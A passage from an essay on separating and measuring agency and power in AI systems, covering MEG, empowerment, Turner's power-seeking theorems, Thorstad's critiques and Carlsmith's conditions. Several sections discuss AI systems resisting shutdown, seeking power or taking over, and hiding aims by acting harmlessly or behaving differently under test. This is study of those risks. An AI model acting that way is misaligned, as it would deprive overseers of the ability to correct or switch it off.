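|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | random | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
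| 2 | p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.531 | −0.469 | 0.531 |
| 2 | p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | random | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 16 | p = 0.9 | 4 | 3.140 | −0.860 | 0.785 |
| 16 | p = 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The log₂ n cancels in the subtraction, leaving

MEG − empowerment = −H.

The difference is therefore never positive, and it is 0 only for a system that always opens the same door. A random chooser gets −1 with two doors, −4 with sixteen and −10 with 1,024, although it pursues nothing each time. The subtraction was supposed to remove the effect of means from the score, but the random chooser's score depends only on its means.

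When every door works, H also measures how much information the system's actual choices carry into the world, because the outcome shows which door it opened. "Agency minus power" is then the negative of this flow of information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe maximising such a flow and pursuing a goal as "opposite activities", because the flow is greatest when choices are random, and a system that pursues a goal well has little need for randomness.

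The ratio treats the extreme cases better, since it gives every random chooser 0 and every perfect one 1. Between these extremes, it still changes with the number of doors. At p = 0.9 it rises from 0.531 with two doors to 0.785 with sixteen, and it approaches 0.9 as n grows. The difference falls over the same range, so the two corrections rank these systems' agency in opposite orders. One could defend the ratio's rise, because finding the favourite nine times in ten is more impressive among sixteen doors than between two.

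They disagree partly because it isn't clear what should stay fixed when a system gets more doors. The table keeps p fixed, but a system might keep β fixed instead. With two doors, a system with p = 0.9 opens its favourite nine times as often as the alternative. If β stays fixed, it would open its favourite nine times as often as *each* of fifteen alternatives, and so find the favourite with probability 9/24, or 0.375. Its MEG would be 0.604 bits, not much more than the 0.531 it had with two doors, but the difference would drop from −0.469 to −3.396 and the ratio from 0.531 to 0.151. For a system like this, uncorrected MEG changes the least of the three scores when doors are added. Choosing a correction therefore requires knowing how extra options affect the system's mistakes, which can't be learned from a single setting.

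#### A jammed wheel

The table also assumes the observer knows there is a favourite. Suppose a robot with a jammed wheel always rolls through door 3. If the observer may attribute any goal about outcomes to it, the robot gets the full 4 bits for the goal of reaching whatever is behind door 3. Ruling out preferences about the robot's own actions doesn't prevent this, because each door leads to a different outcome, so a preference among outcomes is in effect a preference among actions.

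A better test is to tell the system to fetch a randomly chosen outcome on each trial, and to assign a utility of 1 when it fetches the right one. A system that obeys nine times in ten gets the same scores as in the table. The jammed robot is right one time in sixteen, which is no better than chance, so its MEG for obeying is 0. The utility function has to depend on both the instruction and the outcome, as MacDermott and colleagues note for systems that take instructions. If it depended only on the outcome, even a perfectly obedient system would score 0, because over many trials it would visit every door equally often.

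### Doors that sometimes swap

Now let there be two doors and a system that always opens the one marked with its favourite. After it chooses, a fault sends it to the other outcome with probability e. The system can't see the fault coming. As for the mouse on the icy floor, empowerment is

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

| Chance of a swap, e | Empowerment (bits) | MEG (bits) | MEG − empowerment (bits) | MEG ÷ empowerment |
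|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 | 1.88 |
| 0.49 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.9997 | about 3,470 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Empowerment falls smoothly to 0 as the doors become less reliable. MEG stays at 1 bit until the system's choice has no effect, then drops to 0. At that point, the difference between the two drops from almost 1 bit to 0. The ratio of MEG to empowerment grows without limit as empowerment approaches 0, and is undefined once both are 0.

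The jump comes from the way MEG fits β. Opening the favourite's door has an expected utility of 1 − e and opening the other has e, so the choice is worth 1 − 2e. The model opens the favourite's door with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2e))).

If the choice is worth less, a larger β makes up for it exactly. For example, to represent a system that opens its favourite's door nine times in ten, β has to be about 2.7 when e = 0.1 and about 110 when e = 0.49, but the fit is equally good. For the same reason, MEG doesn't depend on the units of utility, and multiplying all the stakes by 0.02 leaves it unchanged. Multiplying them by 0, as happens at e = 0.5, does change it, because no β can then produce a preference.

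So MEG requires some influence over the goal for agency, but doesn't treat more influence as more agency. This is defensible, because a gambler who always takes a 51 per cent chance over a 49 per cent one seems to be trying to win just as much as someone with better odds. The gambler's choices are good evidence of this, but the results are very weak evidence. Ten choices of the favourite's door provide 10 bits of evidence against random choice. At e = 0.49, an observer who saw only the outcomes would need about 35,000 trials to expect 10 bits.

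The jump causes problems when e has to be estimated. Suppose e is really 0.5 and an experimenter estimates it by counting swaps in 1,000 trials. The count will differ from 500 about 97 times in 100. An experimenter who used such an estimate uncorrected would calculate a MEG of 1 bit for a system that has no influence. Errors in either direction have this effect, because MEG scores the pursuit and the avoidance of an outcome alike. Making MEG negative for results worse than chance would turn the jump from 1 to 0 into a jump from 1 to −1 as e passes 0.5.

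Fixing β in advance would remove the jump. With β = 5, the model's advantage over random guessing would be 0.990 bits at e = 0, 0.974 at e = 0.1, 0.070 at e = 0.49 and 0 at e = 0.5. But the score would again depend on the units of utility.

Noise also undermines the subtraction, because a system that makes mistakes can get a perfect corrected score if its doors are equally unreliable. If the system opens its favourite's door nine times in ten and the doors swap one time in ten, MEG and empowerment are both 0.531 bits. The difference is therefore 0 and the ratio is 1, exactly as for a system that always opens its favourite's door when the doors never swap.

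#### Other faults

Where the jump occurs depends on the kind of fault. Suppose that, instead of swapping, a door leads to an empty corridor with probability e. An observer can then tell whether the door failed and, if it didn't, which door the system chose. Empowerment is 1 − e bits, so it is 0.9 when e = 0.1, compared with 0.531 for swapping doors, and still 0.5 when e = 0.5. MEG remains 1 bit until the doors fail every time.

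Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person attains either of two goals with probability 0.9 and failure leads to a third outcome. Observing the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about which goal the person had. The success rate alone guarantees only 0.531 bits, because failure could instead have meant reaching the other goal, as it does when the doors swap.

Power and measured agency can also depend on what the system knows. *Empowerment* distinguishes the empowerment of an agent that has no information about the state of the world from the average empowerment of one that knows the state. If a lamp showed in advance whether the doors were going to swap, the system could get its favourite every time. Even at e = 0.5, its average empowerment would be 1 bit, and so would its MEG if it used the lamp, although the doors would be no more reliable than before.

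### Which results depend on the measures

MEG scores a goal by how well it predicts the system's choices. The original proposal was to predict behaviour in terms of its effects on the surrounding world, which makes a large difference when the doors are unreliable. A closer substitute may be Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' "goal revelation", which is how much information an observer gets from the course of events about which goal someone is pursuing.

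Suppose the favourite is equally likely to be behind any door. When the doors always work, goal revelation is the same as MEG, so the earlier table doesn't change. When two doors swap with probability e, a perfect chooser's goal revelation equals its empowerment, so the difference (goal revelation minus empowerment) is always 0. Its goal revelation falls continuously to 0, passing through 0.531 bits at e = 0.1 and 0.0003 bits at e = 0.49. For the careless system with unreliable doors (e = 0.1), goal revelation is 0.320 bits and the difference is −0.211, so it no longer ties with the perfect chooser.

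Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment, so with this pair of measures, goal revelation minus empowerment is never positive, whatever the noise. The jump and the positive differences in the second table come from using MEG. The random chooser's difference still falls by one bit each time the number of doors doubles, because its empowerment grows while its choices carry no information about a goal.

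That penalty appears whenever a random chooser has an agency of 0 and the measure of power rises with the number of doors regardless of what the system does. Turner et al.'s POWER is one such measure. If we ignore the mismatch in units and subtract POWER from agency, the random chooser gets −0.67 with two doors and −0.94 with sixteen. But a perfect chooser gets 0.33 and 3.06, so the rule that the difference is never positive doesn't hold for POWER.

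The penalty disappears if power depends on what the system would actually attain, as in Heitzig and Potham's measure. A random chooser attains any given goal with probability 1/n. If the exponent ζ is 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, the n probabilities add up to 1, so the chooser's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits for any number of doors. MEG minus power is then 0 for both the random and the perfect chooser. For the system that finds its favourite nine times in ten, the difference is −0.317 with two doors and −0.708 with sixteen.

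With ζ = 2, the random chooser's power is −log₂ n. Subtracting this power gives the random chooser a score of +1 with two doors and +4 with sixteen, while a perfect chooser still gets 0. The random chooser's score now rises with every extra door, and it ranks above the perfect chooser, which always achieves its goal.

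## Where agency and power depend on each other

Better measures might avoid some of the odd scores in the door example, but if agency and power depend on each other, no formula can remove one without changing the other. There are four main reasons to think they do: pursuing a goal seems to require some power over the outcome, skill seems to belong to both, it is hard to infer the goals of a system with few options, and goals give a system reasons to acquire power.

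Whether these arguments succeed depends on what "separate" means. Two properties are separable in concept if something could have either without the other. They are separable in measurement if we can measure how much of one a system has without the amount of the other affecting the result. They are separable in practice if people can build a system with a lot of one and little of the other, and keep it that way. For example, height and weight are separable in concept, and we can measure them separately with a tape measure and a scale, but they are hard to separate in practice because a child who grows much taller will almost certainly get heavier too.

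### Pursuing a goal without being able to affect it

It sounds wrong to say that someone is pursuing a goal they can't affect. A person can hope for sunshine tomorrow but can't really pursue it. MEG reflects this by dropping to zero when a system's choices no longer affect the goal.

A woman who is completely paralysed and cannot communicate might want to warn her family about a gas leak. She could work out which relative to warn first and what she would say, and revise the plan when she overhears that one of them is away. She would have no power over whether the warning arrives, but anyone who could follow her thoughts would predict them much better by knowing what she wants. She would still choose what to think about next, so one could insist that an agent needs power over something, if only its own thoughts, but this is a much weaker requirement than power over whether its goal is achieved.

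A chess program can lose its influence over a game in a similar way. Suppose another program plays in its place, while the original still receives every position and computes a move. The original's moves no longer affect the game, so its MEG for winning that game is 0. But the program itself hasn't changed, and the goal of winning predicts its moves as well as before. An observer who calculates MEG in a model where those moves reach the board gets the original score.

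This suggests treating goal-directedness as a disposition, like solubility. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and the disconnected program is directed at winning because its moves would serve that goal if they reached the board. Kenton and colleagues' intervention test works this way, since an experimenter can restore a missing connection. The imagined changes must be limited, because even a brick would play to win if an engineer put a chess computer inside it. A reasonable limit is to allow changes to what a system's outputs lead to, but not to how the system produces them.

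The concept of agency still depends somewhat on the concept of power, because saying what a system is pursuing requires describing a situation in which its actions would affect the goal. That situation can be imaginary, so agency requires only possible power, not actual power. Power depends on agency even less. Describing a system's power requires specifying which events count as its actions, but not what those actions are for. For example, a random number generator wired to a country's missiles has no goal, but its next digit could determine whether a war starts.

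### Where to put skill

Competence helps a system achieve its goals and also widens the range of outcomes it can bring about in practice. Turner and colleagues show the second effect in an appendix, where they calculate POWER from the best policy a system knows instead of the best one that exists.

In one example, a system has a very large number of actions. Half of them lead to a room on the left and half to a room on the right. In the left-hand room, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to a second. In the right-hand room, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. A system that learns by trial and error will soon find every end state except the third and fourth. If the rewards of the end states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the system's POWER at the start is as follows.

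| What the system knows | End states it can aim for | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3 | 0.75 |
| Everything | 5 | 0.83 |

The position is the same in every row. Skill even affects which room is better. A system that knows everything has more POWER in the right room (0.75) than in the left (0.67), but one that doesn't know the rare actions has more in the left room (0.67) than in the right (0.50). A ranking of positions that assumes perfect skill could therefore be wrong for everyone who might actually occupy them.

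It seems better to treat competence as a third term, separate from agency and power. If power includes competence, it describes what a system can actually do, but subtracting power from agency also removes competence. If agency includes competence, a clumsy but determined system is less of an agent than a skilful one that is no more determined. Including competence in both is worse, because multiplying agency by power then counts it twice, and subtracting one from the other partly cancels it.

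Competence, the third term, can be hard to distinguish from means. A burglar who has memorised a safe's combination has a skill, while one who carries it on a slip of paper has a means, but both can open the safe. Competence also varies by task, since a chess grandmaster may be bad at burglary. Measuring it therefore requires specifying both a goal and the means available. Although competence is conceptually distinct from agency and power, it can't be measured without information about both.

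### What a weak system reveals

A choice among n options can reveal at most log₂ n bits about the goal behind it. If an observer considers a thousand goals equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 10 bits. That requires at least ten choices between two options, or three choices among sixteen. The observer needs more choices if the system makes mistakes. If a system in the example with doors opens its favourite nine times in ten, an observer who wants 20 bits of evidence against random choice needs about 38 choices on average with two doors, but six or seven with sixteen.

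If a system has only one option, its behavior gives no evidence about its goals. In the models that Turner and colleagues use, every action in the shutdown state leads back to that state, so every policy produces the same future. Someone observing what happens there therefore could not distinguish one goal from another.

How much a system's choices reveal about its aims also depends on which options it has. A prisoner who chooses between tea and coffee every morning for forty years makes nearly 15,000 choices without revealing what he would do if he commanded an army. The most informative options are often too dangerous to offer. A system whose planning accounts for its own weakness may also best serve its aims by behaving exactly as a harmless one would, and then even a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of what those aims are.

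Agency is hard to measure when a system has little power, but this doesn't show that weak systems have no goals. Low agency doesn't make power hard to measure in the same way, because one can work out a system's power from its options without watching it choose. An experimenter can sometimes measure a weak system's agency by offering it more options in a simulation, provided that the system treats those options as real.

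### How goals can lead to power

If instrumental convergence is true, agency tends to produce power. This would make the two hard to separate in practice, though they would still be different properties, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

#### What the theorems prove

Suppose a system can either shut down permanently or go on to one of three places where it can stay. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states. If only the long run matters, an optimal system avoids shutdown in 18 of these assignments (three-quarters) and shuts down in the other 6.

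Turner and colleagues generalise this kind of counting. They use "orbit" to mean the set of all reward functions that can be made by reassigning the same rewards among states. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. They prove that if the options after action *a* contain a copy of the options after action *b*, and the system can reach those options only through *a* or *b*, then at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour *a* as favour *b*. A related theorem, for systems that maximise average reward over the long run, compares the states or cycles in which they could remain. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads immediately to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them do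 not resemble the game's usual score.

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. For example, a system might face three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with one-way doors from A to B and from B to C. It can enter at A or B, and can stay in any room it reaches. Entering at A keeps all three rooms available and gives a POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.67 at B. But a system whose favourite room is B or C wastes time by starting at A, so entering at A is optimal for only one of the three possible favourites. Turner and colleagues use a small example with the same POWER values to show that seeking POWER can be a detour.

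The theorems assume a finite number of states, a system that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy. "Most" also counts every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, which makes some members more likely than others. They say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. It is only a conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

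#### Retargetable and trained systems

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the goal it receives, redirects it towards different outcomes. Suppose a system reaches its favourite of the four end states only 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise ends up in one of the others at random. For the three-quarters of settings in which its favourite isn't shutdown, it shuts down about 13 per cent of the time. Most settings still lead it to usually avoid shutdown, because it is equally reliable at reaching whichever end state it favours. A machine that shut down regardless of its settings would not be retargetable, so the result would not apply to it.

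*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also strengthens the earlier theorem. In an environment with four states where the system could remain, including shutdown, the earlier theorem guaranteed that avoiding shutdown was optimal for at least half of every orbit, and the new result raises this to at least three-quarters. For Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

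The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the extension as translating the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. For a trained system, the setting could be the reward function that developers use in training. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad quotes Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that changing this function would change the system's eventual goals, so that most reward functions would produce advanced systems that tend to seek power. He objects that this goes well beyond what they prove. He also thinks Krakovna and Kramar's theorems about trained agents establish that such agents will keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but not that they will pursue power.

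### Thorstad's objections

The latest version of the critique, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

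Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The classic argument for existential risk needs catastrophic goal pursuit, but goal pursuit alone is enough for agency to be a cause of power. Thorstad concedes something close to this when he says it's unsurprising that artificial agents would seek power in the sense of a better position to achieve their goals. Even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense.

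He argues that the theorems show, at most, that a system with dangerous goals would resist shutdown, and that they don't support the premise that needs support, which is that systems will have dangerous goals. Even a system that strongly prefers to keep its options open need not disempower people, since doing so might reduce its options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A defender can reply that switching a system off is one of the main ways people control it, so a system that resists shutdown has already gained some power over them. That is true, but resisting shutdown still falls far short of taking over the world.

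#### Dreamland

Thorstad next proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the system does things like counting sheep. The system can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and there are three states outside it where the system could stay. If all 100 states have different rewards, the best one is in Dreamland for 97 per cent of the possible reward assignments. By the theorems' reasoning, most systems would enter Dreamland and stay there.

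If real systems would do that, there is an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead treat different ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown also loses its support.

This objection is convincing against arguments that only count states. The problem resembles the one with exits, where treating a lit room and a dark room as different states raised a system's measured power. Turner and colleagues could answer that people mostly train AI systems to achieve things in the outside world, and that both shutdown and Dreamland would prevent this. Neither would help a system whose goal was to keep a factory running. That answer seems right, but it assumes something about which goals systems will have, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to need so few assumptions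 about goals.

#### Goals that a system could have had

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most permutations favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The likelihood depends on how easily he could have ended up with different values. He thinks a superintelligent system with imperfect but substantial capacities for moral learning could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

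One reply is that the permutations represent uncertainty about what training will produce. Suppose developers want a system that prefers shutdown to a thousand other end states. They succeed 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise get a random permutation of the goal they intended. The chance of a system that avoids shutdown is then about 0.05 × 0.999, or 5 per cent. The counting argument provides only the 0.999, so the 0.05 failure rate has to be estimated some other way. Failures also needn't be random. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly, to use Thorstad's example of mild misalignment, might still accept shutdown as its developers intended. The dispute is therefore largely about how often training fails and what the failures look like, which the theorems can't settle.

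Thorstad thinks serious failures are becoming less likely as systems learn from broader data. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence of moral knowledge, but weaker evidence of how the system would act, because a system can state a principle without acting on it. Thorstad's 2024 paper also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

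He also discusses an experiment with an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. He regards this as a failure of simple systems that language models are unlikely to repeat. Even so, it shows another way power and agency can become connected, because the agent had come to pursue as a goal something that was useful only as a means.

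### Being an agent without seeking power

A system can have goals that power would serve and still not seek power. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power in problematic ways, Joe Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions:

- Agency: the system can make and compare plans, its plans actually drive its behaviour, it carries them through, and it considers plans that involve seeking power.
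- Motivation: it cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to acquire power and then use it.
- Incentive: given its motives and its options, seeking power is the best choice overall.

An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may fail the motivation condition, because even if extra computers would help, it has no time to break into them. Opportunity counts as an incentive condition because it's part of the system's options. Carlsmith thinks people often neglect the incentive conditions. Showing that a system has some reason to seek power isn't enough, because other reasons may outweigh it.

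His example is an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, how satisfied she is with her job, and how likely she is to succeed. A simple way to combine these is to say that she will steal if

p(a − i) − (1 − p)f > s,

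where p is the chance of success, a is the value to her of the money, i is her aversion to what she must do to get it, f is how bad failure would be, and s is the value of keeping her job. With a = 10, i = 4, f = 20 and s = 2, she stays honest if p = 0.5, because the left side is −7. If p = 0.95, it is 4.7 and she steals. The change comes at about p = 0.85. An employer who watched her only while the security was good would have no idea.

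Her goals are the same throughout, so this example supports a distinction between agency and power. But it also shows why the causal argument and the problem of evidence make each other worse. Gaining power can make it worthwhile for an agent to seek more, and the behaviour that would have revealed the motive may appear only after the agent has gained that power.

In the extreme case, an AI system could take over the world very easily, by many different routes. Failure would be so unlikely that f hardly mattered, and the system could probably find a route it didn't object to, so i would be small. Seeking power would then be the best choice whenever a exceeded s. Carlsmith concludes that only a weak form of instrumental convergence is necessary here. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which partially defends instrumental convergence, similarly concludes that results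 about it are more likely to predict what artificial agents do if those agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad could respond that a might still be less than s. Most people would find ruling the world unappealing even if success were certain, and so might an AI system with humane values.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to reduce the risk. Motivation control shapes a system's goals, and option control shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. Neither has to be perfect, because a moderate aversion to stealing may be enough when success is unlikely. The two controls are separate precautions only if agency and power are different things.

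### The case for separation

Agency and power would be distinct properties even if they were strongly correlated. Neither requires the other, since the random number generator has power without a goal and the disconnected chess program has a goal without power. The conceptual argument establishes at most that describing a system's goal involves imagining some circumstances in which the system could affect whether the goal is achieved. The correlation still matters to anyone who wants to estimate agency from power. It might be reliable among animals, which evolved to use their abilities to survive, and much less reliable among machines, because designers can choose a machine's goals and tools independently.

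A system's means can also change while its aims stay fixed. The employee's chance of success can change overnight even though she wants the same thing. With an AI system, an experimenter can add or remove tools while keeping the trained parameters and instructions the same, and so measure power separately from agency. But the experiment can fail if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test. Outside an experiment, new means may bring new aims. People sometimes acquire expensive tastes after they get rich, and developers who give a system new tools may also train it to use them, which could change its goals.

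One can divide an agent's abilities into goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the capacity to act. Their separation in practice is easiest to see when different people or systems supply them. A navigation app plans a route, but the driver chooses the destination and turns the wheel. When an executor carries out a will, the goals come from someone who no longer has any power, while the executor does the planning and knows whom to pay. An AI developer could give a planning system a written goal, have another system supply the facts, and let a person decide which steps to carry out.

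Some of these parts are easier to remove than others. A bank can take away a capacity to act by freezing an account in minutes, but it's harder to be sure that a planner has no aims of its own. Training it to succeed at complicated tasks might give it some, and it could then favour plans that served them. People can also undo the separation by connecting the parts. Carlsmith says that when a system is built from modular components, his conditions still apply to the agent as a whole. If a company connects the planner to its bank account and lets it carry out plans without approval, the combined system has both a goal and the power to pursue it, even if no single part does.

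## How baseline, boundary and frame change the result

Anyone measuring the agency or power of a planner that can spend from a company's bank account must first decide whether the account is part of the system or its surroundings. They must also choose a baseline, which is the hypothetical behaviour they compare the system with, and a rule for what counts as a goal. Reasonable people can choose differently and get very different results for the same system.

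### Forgetting that the driver is competent

Yudkowsky's friend gets 10 bits of optimisation power for the drive to the airport only because the baseline is a driver who turns at random. The passenger doesn't believe his friend drives like that. Demski (2023) points out in *Meaning & Agency* that if one sampled journeys from the passenger's real beliefs, the car would arrive in good time whichever way it turned. If the passenger is 95 per cent sure that the journey will be at least this quick, the friend's optimisation power is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. With this baseline, an observer measures less optimisation the more he trusts the driver.

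To get the 10 bits, the passenger has to forget his friend's competence while keeping everything else he knows, such as the road layout and the car's speed. Demski doubts that there is a general procedure for this, because the passenger must already know which part of the world is the agent before he can leave it out. The measure would then be useful for checking a known agent but not for finding an unknown one. A commenter replied that people do this easily when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation. That seems right, but it uses a different baseline. If half of typical drivers would have been as quick, the friend gets 1 bit.

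An observer's real beliefs work better as a baseline when the observer didn't expect an agent. The same commenter imagines climbing a hill, expecting to see forest, and finding a grid of suburban houses. The houses were very improbable given the climber's earlier beliefs, so the score is high without the climber having to deliberately forget anything.

Demski proposes a test that uses the observer's real beliefs throughout. Suppose Alice wonders whether Bob is pursuing a goal with utility function U. She asks what she would do if she had that goal, faced Bob's options and knew his choice. In the simplest version, she sees him as an agent pursuing U if, for every action a that he might choose,

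argmax over a′ of E[U(a′) | Bob chose a] = a,

where the expectation uses Alice's beliefs. In words, she would always copy him. The passenger passes this test at each junction, because if he were driving and learned that his friend would turn left, he would turn left too.

The answer is yes or no, but Demski suggests comparing agents by asking whose choice Alice would follow if she knew both. A commenter showed that this doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose Yusuf guesses a hidden coin correctly three times in four, Zoe does so 99 times in 100, and Xavier says "heads" when Zoe is wrong and "tails" when she is right. Alice prefers Yusuf's guess to Xavier's and Zoe's to Yusuf's. But if she hears only Zoe and Xavier, she will do the opposite of what Zoe recommends whenever Xavier says "heads", because she then knows Zoe is wrong.

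The test also depends on how much the observer knows. A taxi driver who knew a quicker way to the airport would not copy the friend, so the friend would pass the test for the passenger but fail it for the driver. Another objection was that children are clearly agents, even to an adult who does everything better than they do. Demski replies that children often surprise adults in pursuing their own goals, and that an observer could judge them from a deliberately limited point of view. Somebody then has to choose how limited to make it, which is much like choosing a baseline.

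Some measures of power also need a baseline. Performative power compares people's current behaviour with their behaviour after a firm's most disruptive change. Suppose people watch one hour of video a day with the dullest setting of a platform's algorithm, four hours with the most gripping, and something in between with the others. The firm can shift viewing by three hours if it starts at either extreme, but by only 1.5 hours if it starts at a middle setting of 2.5 hours. It can therefore halve its measured power by moving from an extreme to the middle, although the same settings remain available to it.

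### What a measure of optimisation can be

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) asks whether optimisation could be quantified, as Claude Shannon quantified information in bits. A sequel three months later lists the properties such a measure should have and proves that they leave very little choice of measure.

Let p be the baseline, as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. Let q be the distribution that results from the system's action, and u its utility function. The measure OP(p, q, u) should meet six requirements:

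- Continuity: small changes in p, q or u make only small changes to the score.
- Scaling: multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing.
- Translation: adding a constant to u changes nothing.
- Zero: if q has the same expected utility as p, the score is 0.
- Monotonicity: higher expected utility gives a higher score.
- Averaging: if a coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

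The main steps of the proof are short.

1. By the averaging requirement, the score is Σ q(x) f(x), where f(x) is the score for bringing about outcome x with certainty. The function f therefore behaves like a utility function.
2. By monotonicity, f and u rank all distributions over outcomes in the same order. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, they can differ only in their unit and zero point, so f = cu + d with c > 0.
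3. By the zero requirement, the baseline itself scores 0, so d = −c · E_p[u].

It follows that

OP = c · (E_q[u] − E_p[u]),

where c can depend on p and u but not on q. For example, c could be 1 divided by the difference in utility between the best outcome and the worst. Whatever c is, the score is just the gain in expected utility over the baseline, in some choice of units.

A drawback of this score is that it barely reflects difficulty. Suppose catching the flight is worth 1 and missing it 0. A friend who always catches it scores 0.999 if a random driver would catch it one time in 1,024, and 0.999999 if a random driver would catch it one time in a million. In Yudkowsky's bits, the two scores are 10 and about 20.

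The sequel leaves open whether some measure of this form could be useful, since someone might find an interesting rule for choosing c. But if complete indifference counts as a utility function, the requirements contradict each other. Scaling u down towards 0 leaves the score unchanged, yet continuity requires it to approach the score for indifference, which is 0. MEG jumps in the door-swapping example for much the same reason.

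One response is to drop some requirements. Yudkowsky's measure violates continuity, zero and monotonicity. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and an optimisation power of 0.58 bits. A system that gets the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2, but its optimisation power averages 0.79 bits. Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to measure. A commenter objected that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it could require more optimisation than getting a menial job, even if the job pays better.

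Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging requirement instead. He proposed defining a system's optimisation as the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as well, so a system gets no credit for wasted effort. The sequel measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. The sequel puts the baseline first, so raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as 0.74 bits, and raising it to 1 counts as infinite. In the reverse order, the values would be 0.53 bits and 1 bit.

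All these formulas take p as an input, so even with an ideal formula, someone would still have to decide what would have happened without the system's optimisation.

### Where the system ends

It isn't always clear what to leave out of the baseline. If the friend follows a navigation app, we have to decide whether the random driver has the app too. If the random driver has it and obeys it, the friend gets almost no credit for the route. Abel and colleagues take a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary can be even less clear in software. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) notes that if somebody writes a learning program as a single series of instructions, the code may not mark where the agent stops and its environment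 starts.

One could draw the boundary of a current AI system around the model alone, the model and its tools, or the company that runs them. The choice can reverse a comparison between agency and power.

In the earlier example of sixteen doors that always work, suppose that every day someone asks a language model for one of the outcomes, chosen at random. The model always passes the request correctly to a program, which opens a door. An old version of the program opens the right door half the time and otherwise opens one of the other fifteen at random. A new version always opens the right door.

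| Line drawn around | Program | MEG (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | MEG − empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | old | 4 | 1.05 | 2.95 |
| The model | new | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The model and the program | old | 1.05 | 4 | −2.95 |
| The model and the program | new | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If we draw the boundary around the model, its decision is which outcome to request from the program. It always makes the best request, so its MEG for fetching what people ask for is 4 bits with either program. The old program is unreliable, which limits the model's empowerment to 1.05 bits. Replacing that program increases the model's power without changing its agency.

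If we draw the boundary around both the model and the program, the decision is which door to open. The doors work perfectly, so empowerment is 4 bits with either program. But a system that includes the old program opens the wrong door half the time, so its MEG is 1.05 bits. Replacing the program now increases agency and leaves power unchanged. Moving the boundary changes the starting relative agency from 2.95 bits to −2.95, although the model, the programs and the doors stay the same.

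If the evaluator draws the boundary around the company, the goal can change too. The model fetches whatever people request, but the company may accept requests only because customers pay for them. The company can also replace the model, buy a better program or rent another building with more doors, so it has far more options than the model. Finding that a model has little power on its own is therefore weak evidence about the power of the company that runs it.

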